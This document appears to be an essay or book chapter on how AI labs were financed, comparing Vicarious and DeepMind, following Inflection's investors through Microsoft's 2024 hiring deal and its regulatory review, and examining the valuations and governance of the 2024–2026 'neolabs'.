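Vicarious's main invention, the Recursive Cortical Network, could learn to recognise objects from far fewer examples than most neural networks need. It could do this because it started with assumptions borrowed from the brain's visual system, such as treating an object's outline separately from its surface.

In autumn 2013 the company announced that its software could solve CAPTCHAs, the distorted-letter puzzles that websites use to check that visitors are human. It published the method in *Science* four years later. A 2019 paper in *Science Robotics* described robots that learned simple concepts from pictures and applied them to real objects.

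Vicarious then turned to industrial robots. It planned to start with industrial work and move on to general-purpose robots and human-level AI, which it compared on its website to Amazon starting as a bookshop. It predicted that in fifteen years robots would be as common and easy to use as mobile phones, and called AGI "the finish line". Customers such as Pitney Bowes, a mailing and logistics company, could pay for robots as a service.

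In April 2022 Alphabet's robotics company, Intrinsic, agreed to buy the business for an undisclosed price, so it isn't clear whether Vicarious's investors made or lost money. Intrinsic announced that Phoenix and a group of engineers would join it, while George and a smaller team would go to DeepMind. Nine months later Intrinsic laid off 40 people, or nearly 20% of its staff, according to The Information.

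### What investors could have seen

| | DeepMind | Vicarious | Could investors see the difference by early 2014? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | Neural networks that learned by trial and error | A network modelled on the visual system | Yes, but they couldn't be sure which would work better |
| Talent | About fifty researchers, many from leading PhD programmes | A secretive company built around George's ideas | Partly |
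| Money raised by then | About $65 million | At least $55 million | There was little difference |
| Money afterwards | Nearly $10 billion from Google over a decade | Roughly $200 million from investors | No |
| Exit | $650 million in 2014 | Undisclosed price in 2022 | Only DeepMind's |

An investor in 2010 or 2011 had almost no way to tell which lab would do better, because each had a neuroscientist among its founders, money from Founders Fund and no product.

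By early 2014, the Toronto image-recognition network had strengthened the case for ordinary neural networks, DeepMind's Atari program had learned several games, and Vicarious had shown that its software could solve one kind of puzzle. DeepMind's result was better evidence of generality, but Vicarious's was also impressive because people had designed the puzzle to defeat machines. An investor could also reasonably have thought that learning from few examples was closer to human intelligence.

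DeepMind also published the details of its Atari program soon after building it, which let outside experts judge the work and probably helped with hiring. When Vicarious announced its Series A, readers of the forum post complained that the company had given its algorithm a fancy name without explaining how it worked. One wrote that the only evidence that the algorithm beat existing methods seemed to be the $15 million Vicarious had just raised. An anchor investor's money can reassure people even when they learn nothing about the science from it.

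Money mattered most after Google bought DeepMind. Everything Vicarious ever raised would have lasted about three months at the rate Google spent on DeepMind. More money might not have made Vicarious's method work, but DeepMind could afford to try many methods and drop the ones that failed.

### Inflection's pitch

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, left Google in 2022 and joined the venture firm Greylock Partners, where Reid Hoffman was a partner. That March, he and Hoffman founded Inflection with Karén Simonyan, a former DeepMind researcher. Hoffman had pledged $1 billion to Suleyman's earlier attempt to take DeepMind out of Google.

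Inflection's mission was to make a personal AI available to everyone in the world. Its chatbot, Pi, launched in May 2023 as a kind and supportive companion that would chat and give advice but wouldn't write code. Shin and Kahn (2023), in *Bill Gates, along with Eric Schmidt and Nvidia, just minted another A.I*, quote Gates as saying that people with a personal agent would never go to a search site or Amazon again. An investor who agreed with him could back Inflection without believing that anyone would soon build AGI.

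Inflection's research plan was much closer to an AGI lab's. Suleyman wanted to train models at least ten times larger than GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model. To do this, Inflection was working with Nvidia and the cloud company CoreWeave to build a cluster of 22,000 Nvidia H100 chips.

Inflection AI (2023) announced on 29 June that it had raised $1.3 billion in a round led by Microsoft, Hoffman, Gates, Eric Schmidt and Nvidia. All of these investors except Nvidia had also joined its first round in early 2022, which raised $225 million and included Greylock and others. Two of the others, Demis Hassabis and Horizons Ventures, knew Suleyman well. Horizons had rescued DeepMind's third round.

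The 2023 round valued Inflection at $4 billion. Hu and Varghese report in *Microsoft pays Inflection $650 million in licensing deal while poaching top talents* that investors paid partly in cloud credits. Some of the cash would go towards Nvidia's chips. Inflection was therefore a customer of Microsoft and Nvidia as well as an investment, and they could earn something from it even if Pi failed.

### Hoffman's four roles

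Hoffman co-founded Inflection, sat on its board and invested his own money in both rounds. He was also a partner at Greylock, which invested in the first round, and a director of Microsoft, which invested in both.

These roles helped Inflection raise money, since Hoffman could vouch for Suleyman to people who trusted him. They became a problem once Microsoft wanted Inflection's staff. Hoffman had a duty as a Microsoft director to protect its shareholders, who would benefit from a low price, but he had reasons to want a high one as an Inflection director and investor. Directors with a conflict like this normally don't vote on the deal, but they still have an interest in the result.

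When the deal became public, Hoffman wrote on LinkedIn that all of Inflection's investors would have a "good outcome", according to Silicon UK's *Microsoft Pays Inflection AI $650m After Poaching Staff*.

### The March 2024 deal

On 19 March 2024 Microsoft announced that it had hired Suleyman to run a new consumer AI division, with Simonyan as its chief scientist. Microsoft also hired most of Inflection's 70 staff. Inflection stayed a separate company and kept Pi and its intellectual property.

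Fast Company's *Microsoft’s Inflection AI grab likely cost more than $1 billion* reports that Microsoft and Inflection confirmed that Microsoft paid $620 million for a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's technology. Microsoft paid another $33 million for Inflection's promise not to sue over the hiring. (Silicon UK gives $30 million for the second payment.) A source told Fast Company that the whole deal was probably worth more than $1 billion, including pay for the new employees.

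The $653 million comes to about $9 million for each of the 70 staff. Ten years earlier, Google's negotiator had first valued DeepMind at about $10 million for each core person.

Inflection said it had more than a million daily users, but Pi was free and the next models would be expensive to train. *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024), by Britain's merger regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority, gives one side's explanation for the hiring, which was that the team could keep working on consumer AI with Microsoft's money while the remaining company sold its technology to businesses. Google's Larry Page had made Hassabis much the same offer in 2013, but Inflection had already raised more than twenty times as much as DeepMind had by then.

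### How the investors got their money back

According to Fast Company's source, first-round investors were promised $1.50 for each dollar they had put in, and second-round investors $1.10.

| Round | Amount invested | Promised per dollar | Cost of paying everyone in cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2022 | $225 million | $1.50 | $337.5 million |
| June 2023 | $1.3 billion | $1.10 | $1.43 billion |

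Together, these promises would have cost almost $1.8 billion, far more than Microsoft's $653 million. According to an internal document seen by Fast Company, Inflection planned to spend only $380 million to buy back shares. That would have paid the first-round investors in full and left about $42 million for everyone else.

Most second-round investors therefore can't have received all their money in cash from this buyback. Microsoft had little reason to pay itself back, and Inflection may not have used all its cloud credits. Other investors may have kept shares in the remaining company, but neither company has published a full account.

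For the first-round investors, a 50% return over about two years is roughly 22% a year. This was a good result for a company that had just lost nearly all its staff, though far short of the large wins that venture funds depend on. The investors had also risked losing everything, and they recovered their money because Microsoft wanted the staff and was willing to compensate the shareholders.

### A merger without a purchase

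Fortune (2024) argued on the day of the announcement that Microsoft could not have bought Inflection outright without a challenge from regulators, who were already examining its partnership with OpenAI. Microsoft told the CMA that it hadn't wanted to buy Inflection because it already had a chatbot, Copilot, and had no use for Pi or its users.

The test in UK merger law is whether two "enterprises" have stopped being separate, and the law defines an enterprise by its activities. Microsoft argued that it had only hired individuals who chose to resign, and that the deal didn't depend on how many accepted. The CMA decided instead that Microsoft had gained a team with shared knowledge, projects and ways of working, which it could not have assembled by hiring the same number of people separately. The team and its know-how were enough to make the deal a merger, even without the licence.

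The CMA still cleared the deal on 4 September 2024 because it found that Inflection was a weak competitor. Pi had a very small share of UK visits to chatbot websites, and Inflection had struggled to gain or keep users. Rivals weren't worried about Pi's emotional intelligence and could easily have copied its features. The CMA had examined both companies' internal documents, so its findings are better evidence of how Inflection's pitch had worked out than the user figures Inflection announced.

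The European Commission also considered the deal a merger but made no decision, according to The Star's *No merger scrutiny of Microsoft's hiring of Inflection staff, EU says* (2024). Seven EU countries had asked it to investigate, but they withdrew their requests after the EU's top court ruled that countries could not refer deals they lacked the power to review themselves.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) looked into whether Microsoft had structured the deal to avoid a merger review, according to Kiplinger's *Microsoft AI Startup Deal Investigated by FTC*. In January 2026 the FTC's chairman said the agency was beginning to examine such deals more generally. CNA's *US FTC to scrutinize Big Tech's talent acquisition deals, Bloomberg News reports* noted that regulators had not yet undone any of them.

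### What happened to personal AI

Inflection was a public benefit corporation, but that gave its directors no power to keep the staff from leaving. Suleyman's team kept building consumer AI, now for Copilot, while Inflection turned to business customers under a new chief executive, Sean White. In August 2024, Inflection said it would limit how many messages free users could send to Pi, to save computing power.

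Inflection has since returned to its original idea on a much smaller scale. In July 2026 it launched Pi Journeys, which helps people through changes such as becoming a parent or starting a new career (Inflection AI, 2026). Hoffman is still on the board. The company has about 60 staff and has raised no new money since the deal, according to Observer's *Inflection AI’s Second Act With CEO Sean White* (2026).

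## Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines, Ineffable Intelligence and Discovery Loop, 2024–2026

Inflection raised $225 million in its first round in early 2022. Since 2024, several researchers who left the large AI labs have raised $1 billion or more in their first rounds, before they had anything to sell. Journalists call their companies "neolabs". Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders’*, describes them as the next generation of frontier AI companies and notes that many of their founders come from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

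There is no agreed list of neolabs, so the totals vary. Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* cites The Economist's count of 29 labs that started within two years and together raised $23 billion. Radical Ventures, a venture firm that invests in neolabs, counts more than 40 and puts the total at $40 billion over three years.

| Lab | Date of round | Amount | Lead investors | Reported valuation | Share sold, if that is post-money |
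|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | September 2024 | $1 billion | Not announced | $5 billion | 20% |
| Safe Superintelligence | Spring 2025 | $2 billion | Greenoaks Capital | $32 billion | 6% |
| Thinking Machines | July 2025 | $2 billion | Andreessen Horowitz | $12 billion | 17% |
| Ineffable Intelligence | April 2026 | $1.1 billion | Sequoia Capital, Lightspeed | $5.1 billion | 22% |
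| Discovery Loop | December 2026 | $1.2 billion | Radical Ventures, Khosla Ventures | Not announced | Unknown |

### Why first rounds grew so large

Ineffable's first big round was nearly 500 times the size of DeepMind's first cheque in 2010, partly because of the cost of computers. In 2017 Ilya Sutskever asked Elon Musk for up to $12 million worth of chips, which seemed a lot to OpenAI at the time. In July 2026 Sutskever's new company, Safe Superintelligence, took a reported $5 billion from Nvidia to increase its computing power tenfold within a year.

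Investors now also have examples to copy. Radical Ventures (2026) argues that Anthropic and Cohere, which sells language models to businesses, set a pattern of research teams leaving leading labs to pursue their own ideas. It says people disputed those bets for years but no longer do. No AGI lab had made anyone rich in 2010, but by November 2026 an investor could point to Jaan Tallinn's Anthropic shares, worth about 260 times what he had paid. Peter Thiel's contrarian reason for backing DeepMind mostly no longer applies.

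Globes' *בלי מוצר ובלי הכנסות* reports that many funds also see a seed round of $100 million or $200 million as a way to lock in about fifteen top researchers before OpenAI, Google or Meta offers them enormous pay. A round can quickly reach $1 billion if the founder wants a larger team and computers for it to use.

A large first round also protects a lab against financing risk, but its investors give up the option of funding a cheap early test before committing more. DeepMind's founders would have struggled to find investors willing to accept this, but neolab founders can find them because several firms usually want to invest at once.

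This competition has changed what an anchor investor does. DeepMind needed Luke Nosek to believe in it when almost nobody else did. The neolabs' founders already have famous results, so their own reputations give other investors much of the confidence that an anchor's name used to provide. The lead investor still sets a price, but may have to persuade the founder to take the money.

### Safe Superintelligence

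Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024, six months after he helped dismiss Sam Altman. In June he founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) with Daniel Levy, a colleague from OpenAI, and Daniel Gross, who had worked on AI at Apple (Fortune, 2024). SSI describes itself as a lab with "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". It says its business model protects its work from short-term commercial pressure.

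SSI told investors it would release nothing until it had built superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms experts in nearly every field. OpenAI and Anthropic had also started without products, but neither had promised to stay that way. Outsiders had little they could check, because SSI would have no customers or revenue and published almost nothing about its research.

Investors still put in $1 billion that September, at a reported valuation of $5 billion. They included Andreessen Horowitz, Sequoia and NFDG, a fund that Gross ran with another investor, Nat Friedman. About six months later, Greenoaks Capital led a $2 billion round. JNS's *Israel-raised pioneer’s Safe Superintelligence startup raises $2b*, which draws on The Wall Street Journal, puts the valuation at $30 billion, while most later reports give $32 billion. The two figures probably describe the same deal before and after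 the $2 billion went in.

SSI had about 20 employees at the time, so investors valued it at about $1.6 billion per employee. Google had paid at most $22 million per core person for DeepMind. Sutskever had told associates only that he had found a "different mountain to climb" and that it showed early promise. James Cham of the venture firm Bloomberg Beta, which had not invested, told the Journal, "Everyone is curious about exactly what he’s pushing and exactly what the insight is."

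An investor who paid that price and wanted a return of 20% a year for ten years would need SSI to have an expected value of about $200 billion at the end, even with no dilution. If the investor thought SSI had a 10% chance of success and would otherwise be worth nothing, a successful SSI would have to be worth about $2 trillion. If SSI also sold 20% of itself in each of five later rounds, it would have to be worth about $6 trillion. A company that owned the first superintelligence might be worth that much, but a modest success would probably not produce the return the investor wanted.

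Meta tried to buy SSI in 2025, and SSI reportedly turned it down. Gross then left. Longterm Wiki dates his departure to July 2025, and *השקעה מאנבידיה ומועד השקה* (גלעד, 2026) reports that he went to Meta. Sutskever took over as chief executive. SSI still raised more money after losing Gross, the founder who knew most about fundraising.

On 27 July 2026 SSI announced a "substantial" investment from Nvidia. The companies didn't disclose the amount, but The Economist, cited by Singh, puts it at $5 billion. According to Dina's *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (2026), SSI said its research was now "worth scaling". Exame's *Nvidia investe na startup mais secreta da IA* (2026) reports that Nvidia agreed to invest only after getting "rare access" to SSI's secret work. This is the closest SSI has come to an outside test, similar to Jeff Dean's inspection of DeepMind's code in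 2013. But Nvidia also had a commercial interest in selling chips, and it hasn't published what it saw.

Sutskever says Safe Superintelligence's research focuses on overlooked aspects of how the human brain works, according to The Insider's *Nvidia вложила несколько миллиардов долларов в ИИ-стартап экс-научного директора OpenAI Ильи Суцкевера*. DeepMind and Vicarious told their first investors something similar.

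By August, SSI had more than 50 employees, and some of its investors were reportedly pressing it to show progress towards a product. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) quotes one of them, Gavin Baker of the fund Atreides, as saying that a first language model would appear within days. The article also reports speculation that the model can keep learning after training by updating its own weights as it reads. No confirmed launch has followed. If SSI releases a model that falls short of superintelligence, it will have abandoned the promise on which it raised its first $3 billion.

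SSI has not published its investors' voting rights. Even without votes, investors could put pressure on SSI by refusing to fund its next round, because it has no income. SSI is protected from commercial pressure only while it has cash or can raise more from an investor such as Nvidia.

### Thinking Machines

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, launched Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025. She said it would "empower humanity through advancing collaborative general intelligence", and described AI that people could work with through conversation and sight. That July, the company raised $2 billion at a valuation of $12 billion. Andreessen Horowitz led the round, and Nvidia, its rival AMD and the trading firm Jane Street joined. Observer's *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s A.I. Startup Hits $12B Valuation* (2025) attributes the investors' confidence largely to Murati's reputation,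 since the company had shown them very little else.

Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist who used to run the Allen Institute for AI, writes in GeekWire that one investor called a meeting with Thinking Machines "the most absurd pitch meeting".

Murati also got unusual control. Press reports in 2025 said that her board vote would outweigh those of all the other directors combined. The company has not published these terms. If the reports are right, the investors who put in $2 billion could advise her or decline to invest again, but they could not dismiss her. OpenAI's other founders had refused to give Musk that kind of control in 2017.

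Murati had been OpenAI's interim chief executive for part of the five days in 2023 when its board tried to remove Altman, so she had good reason to care who could dismiss whom. *Mira Murati resurfaces with AI governance warning, new product* (Dina, 2026) reports that she argued in June 2026 that AI has too few structural checks. A founder's power to outvote her whole board removes one of the usual checks.

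Murati's voting power could not stop people from leaving Thinking Machines. One co-founder left for Meta in autumn 2025. In January 2026 she told a staff meeting that she had dismissed Barret Zoph, another co-founder and the chief technology officer, for poor performance and for talking to competitors. Two more researchers, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz, resigned by Slack message during the meeting. OpenAI soon announced that it had hired Zoph, Metz and Schoenholz. The Decoder's *Thinking Machines could face tough questions from investors after talent exodus*, which takes these details from The Information, says the departures "rattled" some investors.

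Thinking Machines was trying to raise money at a $50 billion valuation, but DoNews' *Thinking Machines Lab以400亿美元估值融资50亿美元* reports that the talks failed. In September it was discussing a pre-money valuation of at least $40 billion with investors, and Accel, an existing shareholder, might lead the round, according to The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions*. By November it wanted $5 billion at that valuation. Стаценко's *Стартап бывшего техдиректора OpenAI Миры Мурати готовится привлечь $5 млрд* reports that a third of the team had left by then.

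Thinking Machines is seeking a $40 billion valuation, which no investor has yet paid. That is more than three times its valuation in July 2025, though the company has far fewer of the people whom investors backed then. If they had been paying only for the team, the price should have fallen. But the company also has some products. It sells Tinker, a service for customising AI models, and in November it announced Inkling 2 Small, a second-generation model whose weights it planned to publish.

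### Ineffable Intelligence

David Silver joined DeepMind soon after its founding and led its work on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to get more reward. He left in late 2025 to start Ineffable Intelligence in London. He wants to build a "superlearner" that discovers knowledge for itself, from basic movement to new science, without relying on human-produced data.

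Silver compares human data to a fossil fuel that has provided "an amazing shortcut", according to City AM's *Former Deepmind star lands $1.1bn backing for AI startup*. He expects human knowledge to limit language models because they learn mostly from what people have written. A program that learns from the results of its own actions could in principle keep improving. He and the computer scientist Richard Sutton made this argument in a paper on the "Era of Experience", which predicts that learning from experience will eventually matter far more than the human data used in today's systems.

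Silver's best evidence comes from games. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, began by studying human games. Its successor AlphaZero learned only by playing against itself, and became stronger. But Go has fixed rules, a computer can simulate it perfectly with very little computation, and everyone agrees who has won. A program learning biology this way would need either a simulation that matches real cells or a very large number of slow experiments, and somebody would have to decide what counts as a good result. The Decoder's *Deepmind veteran David Silver raises $1B seed round to build superintelligence* says that Ineffable's approach depends on world models, internal simulations that let a program predict what its actions will do. The hardest question for an investor to judge is probably whether these models can be accurate enough outside games.

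The established labs also use reinforcement learning, usually after training a model on text. So Silver could be right that it is important and still be wrong to skip the text training.

Ineffable had an early supporter in Heather Gorham, a partner at the small venture firm Flying Fish. She approached Silver in early 2024, nearly two years before he left DeepMind, in case he ever started a company. Her firm made the first investment in Ineffable, and she has since joined Ineffable's staff. Her role was similar to Nosek's in funding DeepMind, except that Silver did not have to rely on her firm for the next investment. When Silver left DeepMind, two Sequoia partners flew to London to meet him, whereas Demis Hassabis had spent months in 2010 preparing for one minute with Thiel in California.

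Sequoia and Lightspeed led the $1.1 billion round, which Ineffable announced on 27 April 2026. Both firms explained the investment mainly by talking about Silver. Sonya Huang of Sequoia said that "less than a handful of people" had done truly foundational work and that he was one of them.

Ineffable's reported valuation of $5.1 billion is almost certainly post-money, because the Financial Times had reported a valuation of about $4 billion before the new money. The new investors therefore own 21.6% of the company for their $1.1 billion, and existing shareholders kept 78.4%. (If the $5.1 billion were pre-money, the new investors would own only 17.7%.) For the new investors to make ten times their money, Ineffable must be worth $51 billion if it never issues another share. If it sells 20% in each of five later rounds, their stake shrinks to about 7%, and the required valuation rises to about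 $156 billion.

Founders Fund alone held 27.4% of DeepMind when Google bought it, enough to block a change to the company's constitution. Ineffable's seed investors put in vastly more money, but together they hold less than the quarter of the votes needed to do this, assuming one vote per share and that everyone votes. They may have negotiated vetoes in a private agreement.

Company records show that Geordie Rose, a Canadian entrepreneur and friend of Silver's, registered Ineffable in November 2025. Silver became a director only in January, after he had officially left DeepMind. Rose stopped being a "person with significant control" a month later and stepped down as a director in July. Kahn reports that by September Ineffable had given the title of co-founder to six new recruits, including Gorham and four of Silver's former DeepMind colleagues. The company has no product yet.

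Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, made a similar argument about the limits of language models when he raised $1.03 billion for AMI Labs in March 2026. *The Virgin Unicorns*, a copy of Etzioni's article, gives the company's valuation as $3.5 billion. Investors bought about 23% of the company if that figure is pre-money, or about 29% if it is post-money.

### What the British government bought

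Two British public bodies joined Ineffable's round. The government-owned British Business Bank invested $20 million, according to CNA's *UK-based AI startup Ineffable raises $1.1 billion in Europe's largest seed financing*. That bought about 0.4% of the company at the round's price. The government's new Sovereign AI fund also invested but won't say how much. Computer Weekly's *Government funds self-learning AI company* reports that the fund usually invests £1 million to £10 million, and £10 million would have bought roughly 0.25%.

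The government's main reason was national interest. The technology secretary, Liz Kendall, says in the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *UK backs company building breakthrough AI that can discover new knowledge* that she wants Britain to be an "AI maker" and not just an "AI taker". Josephine Kant, who runs the fund's investments, said founders should "never have to choose" between their ambition and their home. DeepMind stayed in London after its sale to Google, an American company.

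The state's stake of less than 1% in Ineffable is too small to block a sale like DeepMind's to Google. A golden share would let the state do so, but none has been reported. Google is now also an Ineffable shareholder.

The UK government's Sovereign AI Fund says it matches venture investors' terms and can also offer fast visas and up to a million hours of GPU time. For a small start-up, the GPU time could be worth more than the investment. But the 22,000-chip cluster that Inflection planned in 2023 would have used up a million hours in less than two days, so the visas may matter more to a lab with $1.1 billion.

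The fund's entire £500 million, or roughly $650 million, would not have covered Ineffable's round. To be the anchor investor in a lab like this, a government would need a much larger fund. Britain bought a small share of a company that private investors already wanted to back. That is a cheap way to build a relationship with the company, but it makes it hard to tell what the public money changed.

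### Discovery Loop

Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left in August 2026 to found Discovery Loop with Sanjay Ghemawat, Quoc Le and Oriol Vinyals, who had worked with him for 14 to 30 years. They want to automate the experimental loop, in which a researcher proposes a hypothesis, tests it and uses the result to choose the next test. They are starting with machine learning, where a computer can run the whole experiment, and hope to move on to most of the 14 "grand challenges" listed by the US National Academy of Engineering.

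Discovery Loop will be its own first customer. If its system speeds up AI research, the company should be able to use it to build a better system. Recursive Superintelligence, another neolab, is after something similar, as its name suggests. (It is a different company from Ricursive Intelligence, which has raised $335 million.)

On 2 December, Dean announced in *Our Seed Round* (2026) that the company had raised $1.2 billion. Radical Ventures and Khosla Ventures led the round, and Lightspeed, Kleiner Perkins, Doerr Capital and Alphabet joined. In 2019 Vinod Khosla had apologised to his own investors for putting $50 million into OpenAI, but in 2026 his firm co-led a round that, according to Dean, had more willing investors than it could take.

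More than 200 individuals also invested, including Geoffrey Hinton, whose group built the image-recognition network of 2012; the biochemist Jennifer Doudna; and LeCun, who runs his own lab. Dean does not give the amounts. None of these investors needed to anchor the round, so their main value is probably in vouching for the science and in recruiting. A young researcher choosing among several rich labs may well notice which one Hinton invested in.

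Discovery Loop had 43 staff by December and had run more than 5,000 automated loops, in which AI agents try to improve its models and other software. Dean claims that his team is at least ten times as productive per person as others he has seen. Infobae's *Jeff Dean, exjefe científico de Google, recaudó USD 1.200 millones* (2026) points out that he gives no data for this. Investors also can't learn much from the number of loops without knowing how many produced a useful improvement. The company has shown early results to a few other businesses but has not announced a product or a date for one.

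Discovery Loop is a public benefit corporation whose stated purpose is to bring the benefits of science and technology to the world faster. Dean has not announced anything like Anthropic's trust or OpenAI's former cap on investor returns. The company has not disclosed its valuation or who controls the votes. If it sold about the same share of its equity as Thinking Machines or Ineffable did, it would be worth between $5.5 billion and $7.2 billion.

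### Nvidia and Google as suppliers and shareholders

Nvidia invested in the first large rounds of Thinking Machines, Ineffable and AMI Labs, and later in SSI. Google or its parent, Alphabet, owns part of SSI, Ineffable and Discovery Loop. Both companies also sell computing power to labs so, as at Inflection, they can gain even if their shares in the labs end up worthless.

Suppose a chip company invests $5 billion in a lab, the lab spends $4 billion of it on the company's chips, and the company makes a gross profit of 70 cents on each dollar of sales. The company gets $2.8 billion back as gross profit, so it breaks even if its shares in the lab are worth $2.2 billion. A venture firm that paid the same price would need its shares to be worth $5 billion.

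This works only if the lab would not have bought the chips anyway and the chip company could not have sold them to someone else. SSI meets the first condition fairly well, because it had mostly used Google's TPU chips until Nvidia invested. The second condition is more doubtful. When customers are already waiting for every chip Nvidia can make, a sale to SSI only replaces a sale to somebody else, and Nvidia takes much the same risk with its $5 billion as any other investor.

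Nvidia also gained a well-known user for its new Vera Rubin computers and a look at research that almost nobody outside SSI had seen. 余 (2026) says in *英伟达给 GPT 之父Ilya Sutskever花了50亿美元* that Nvidia pulled SSI away from a rival's hardware system and had used the same mix of money and computing power with Thinking Machines.

Some of Nvidia's investments look more like insurance. Flapping Airplanes, a neolab that wants to train AI with far less data and computing power, raised about $1 billion in 2026, and Ámbito's *Neolabs* lists Nvidia among the investors. If the lab succeeds, customers might need fewer Nvidia chips, but Nvidia would own part of the lab.

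Google's position is different because many of the founders used to work for it. It could not keep Silver or Dean, but it could buy shares in their new labs. In July 2026 it also signed a deal to supply Ineffable with cloud computing. If one of the labs succeeds with a method that Google's own researchers neglected, Google will own part of that lab. A shareholder that is also the cloud supplier may hear earlier than others that a lab is looking for a buyer, although nobody has reported that Google has a right to buy any of the three.

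SSI now has both companies as shareholders and can use the competition between them to get better terms, as Anthropic does with its cloud suppliers. Ineffable would have less bargaining power if it came to depend on Google for its computers.

Because suppliers have these other reasons to invest, the price they pay is weaker evidence of a lab's prospects than the price a venture firm pays. Venture firms led the first rounds of Thinking Machines, Ineffable and Discovery Loop, so suppliers' motives don't directly explain those valuations. Suppliers may have raised them indirectly, since a venture firm can pay more if it expects Nvidia to fund the next round.

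### Scarce people or a bubble?

Etzioni writes of the neolabs, "The thesis is the product. The product is a promise." He cites Howard Marks, a co-founder of the investment firm Oaktree, who said investors were engaged in "lottery-ticket thinking". Because the prize would be so large, they back companies that will probably fail. The Economist's *Tech giants, investor spending on AI verging on unhinged* calls the practice "vibe valuing" and argues that valuations across AI are out of control unless superintelligence is close.

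A long-shot investment is sensible if the price is low enough relative to the possible payoff. The companies on Etzioni's list have raised about $30 billion in total, and their combined valuation is about $127 billion. For today's shareholders to earn 20% a year for ten years, their shares would have to be worth about $790 billion. If five more funding rounds each diluted those shareholders by 20%, the companies would have to be worth about $2.4 trillion in total. Anthropic was worth more than $1 trillion at its listing price, so the whole group would be a reasonable investment if about two of the companies reached Anthropic's value, even if the rest became worthless.

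A new lab could succeed, as OpenAI and Anthropic did, but Anthropic had few competitors in 2021. The neolabs have to compete with each other for researchers and with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google for everything else. An investor could be right that superintelligence is close and still lose the whole investment because one of those three builds it first. Most neolabs argue that the large labs are using the wrong method. To succeed, they need to be right about that, and the large labs need to be slow to copy them.

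Investors also hope to get their money back by selling the team if the research fails. Inflection's investors were promised at least $1.10 for each dollar when Microsoft hired its staff in 2024. Whether a sale repays investors depends on how much the lab has raised, not its valuation, because holders of preferred stock are usually repaid first. Microsoft paid about $9 million per person at Inflection. At that price, Discovery Loop's 43 people would bring in about $390 million, a third of the $1.2 billion investors have just put in. The company has presumably not spent much of that money yet, so its investors are fairly safe for now. SSI, with just over 50 people, has raised about $8 billion, or more than $150 million per person.

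A competitor can also hire a lab's staff without paying its shareholders. OpenAI hired three senior researchers from Thinking Machines in one week, and there is no report that it paid the company anything for them. Investors can count on a sale only if the team stays together until a buyer arrives and the founder wants to sell. Sutskever reportedly refused to sell Safe Superintelligence to Meta, a deal that could have given his investors a quick exit.

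The results so far are inconclusive. By The Economist's count, fewer than 35% of the 29 neolabs had released anything commercial by autumn 2026, and only slightly more than half had published code. Most of them are less than two years old, and Anthropic had no product at that age either. Rojas writes in *A San Francisco AI lab with a couple dozen staff* (2026) that venture firms no longer price these labs on their current products. Later investors have usually paid more than earlier ones, as they did at SSI, but this also happens in a bubble before it bursts.

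None of the four labs has been sold or gone public, so their investors' gains exist only on paper. The closest thing to a warning that those gains may not last is that Thinking Machines failed to raise money at a $50 billion valuation and is now seeking $40 billion.

Past booms suggest that both sides could be partly right. If the neolabs follow the pattern that Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf found in busy venture markets, more of them than usual will go bankrupt, but the successes will be worth more. A lab with $1 billion can keep going for a while if investors lose interest. At DeepMind's 2016 spending rate of about $250 million a year, excluding computing costs, Ineffable's money would last more than four years. Computing costs will shorten that considerably, as SSI's plan to grow its computing power tenfold in a year suggests.
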